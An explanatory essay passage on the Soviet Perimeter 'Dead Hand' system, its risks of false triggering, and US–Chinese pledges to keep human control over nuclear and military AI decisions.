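In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system falsely reported several American missiles, apparently because it mistook reflected sunlight for a launch. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, looked for visual confirmation and reported the alarm as false.

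Podvig's history suggests the pressure to launch early was weaker than Yarynich implied. Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch, and planners expected enough missiles to survive to retaliate. If so, Perimeter would have prevented fewer mistakes, though waiting was sound only because backups like Perimeter existed.

*America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) argues that Russian and Chinese weapons are shortening the time American leaders would have to respond, and that the United States needs a system similar to the Soviet Dead Hand.

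### When one event satisfies every check

An active Perimeter creates a new danger, because a false signal could pass its tests. In *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, an analysis for the RAND research institute, Barrett imagines terrorists setting off a nuclear bomb near Washington and another near Moscow during a crisis. The Moscow blast triggers the sensors and cuts the bunker's links to headquarters. The officer inside feels the shock and sees that every condition has been met. He has no way of learning about the bomb near Washington, which would suggest that the Americans were not the attackers.

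Requiring two signs of attack gives much less protection when one event can produce both. Barrett also mentions meteorites, about eight of which explode each year worldwide with the energy of at least 1,000 tons of TNT. If they fall evenly over the Earth, one explodes within 50 kilometres of the Kremlin about once in 8,000 years, and it would trigger the system only if the communication links failed at the same time. A real bomb from an unexpected source is more worrying because it could also cut those links.

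Whether Perimeter makes leaders safer depends heavily on how long it stays on. Suppose, with invented figures, that a two-week crisis occurs once every ten years, that having Perimeter lowers the chance of a mistaken early launch in each crisis by 1 in 2,000, and that the crew would launch in half of all false triggers. If leaders switch the system on only for the crisis, it makes them safer as long as the chance of a false trigger in those two weeks is below 1 in 1,000. If they leave it on for all ten years, the chance must average below about 1 in 260,000 per two-week period.

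Switching a dead hand off between crises also carries a risk. A surprise attack in a calm period could kill the leaders before anyone had activated the system, which is the kind of attack it is supposed to deter. A government that fears such an attack will be tempted to leave the system running. Barrett points out that the risk of a false launch would then persist even if no crisis ever occurred.

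The Perimeter bunker crew is the last protection against a false signal, but it would know less than Petrov did. Petrov could look for confirmation and report to a higher command centre, while the Perimeter crew would have to decide after its links to higher command had failed. An independent source of news, such as a civilian radio receiver on a separate power supply, might help the crew more than another sensor would.

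### Promises of human control

In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar statement that year.

On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru. According to both the White House's and China's accounts of the meeting, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement, with no inspections or definition of "human control".

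US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed a broader agreement after Donald Trump and Xi held talks in Shenzhen in November 2026. He said on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as Lawder and Chiacu (2026) report in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. China's account, as quoted by the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", without singling out weapons.

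Even the scope of the understanding is unclear. Bessent spoke of "any" military decisions, according to The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026), while *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes it as covering major decisions and notes that neither side has explained how it will work. The narrower 2024 statement is more useful for nuclear weapons because both governments published it and it names the decision it covers.

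Russia took part in neither meeting. All of these promises would allow something like Perimeter, because its duty crew is "involved" in a launch. A government could claim that a fully automatic system was under human control because a leader had chosen to switch it on, perhaps weeks earlier and for reasons that no longer applied. To rule that out, a pledge would have to require a living person to decide after the attack, with enough information to recognise a false alarm.
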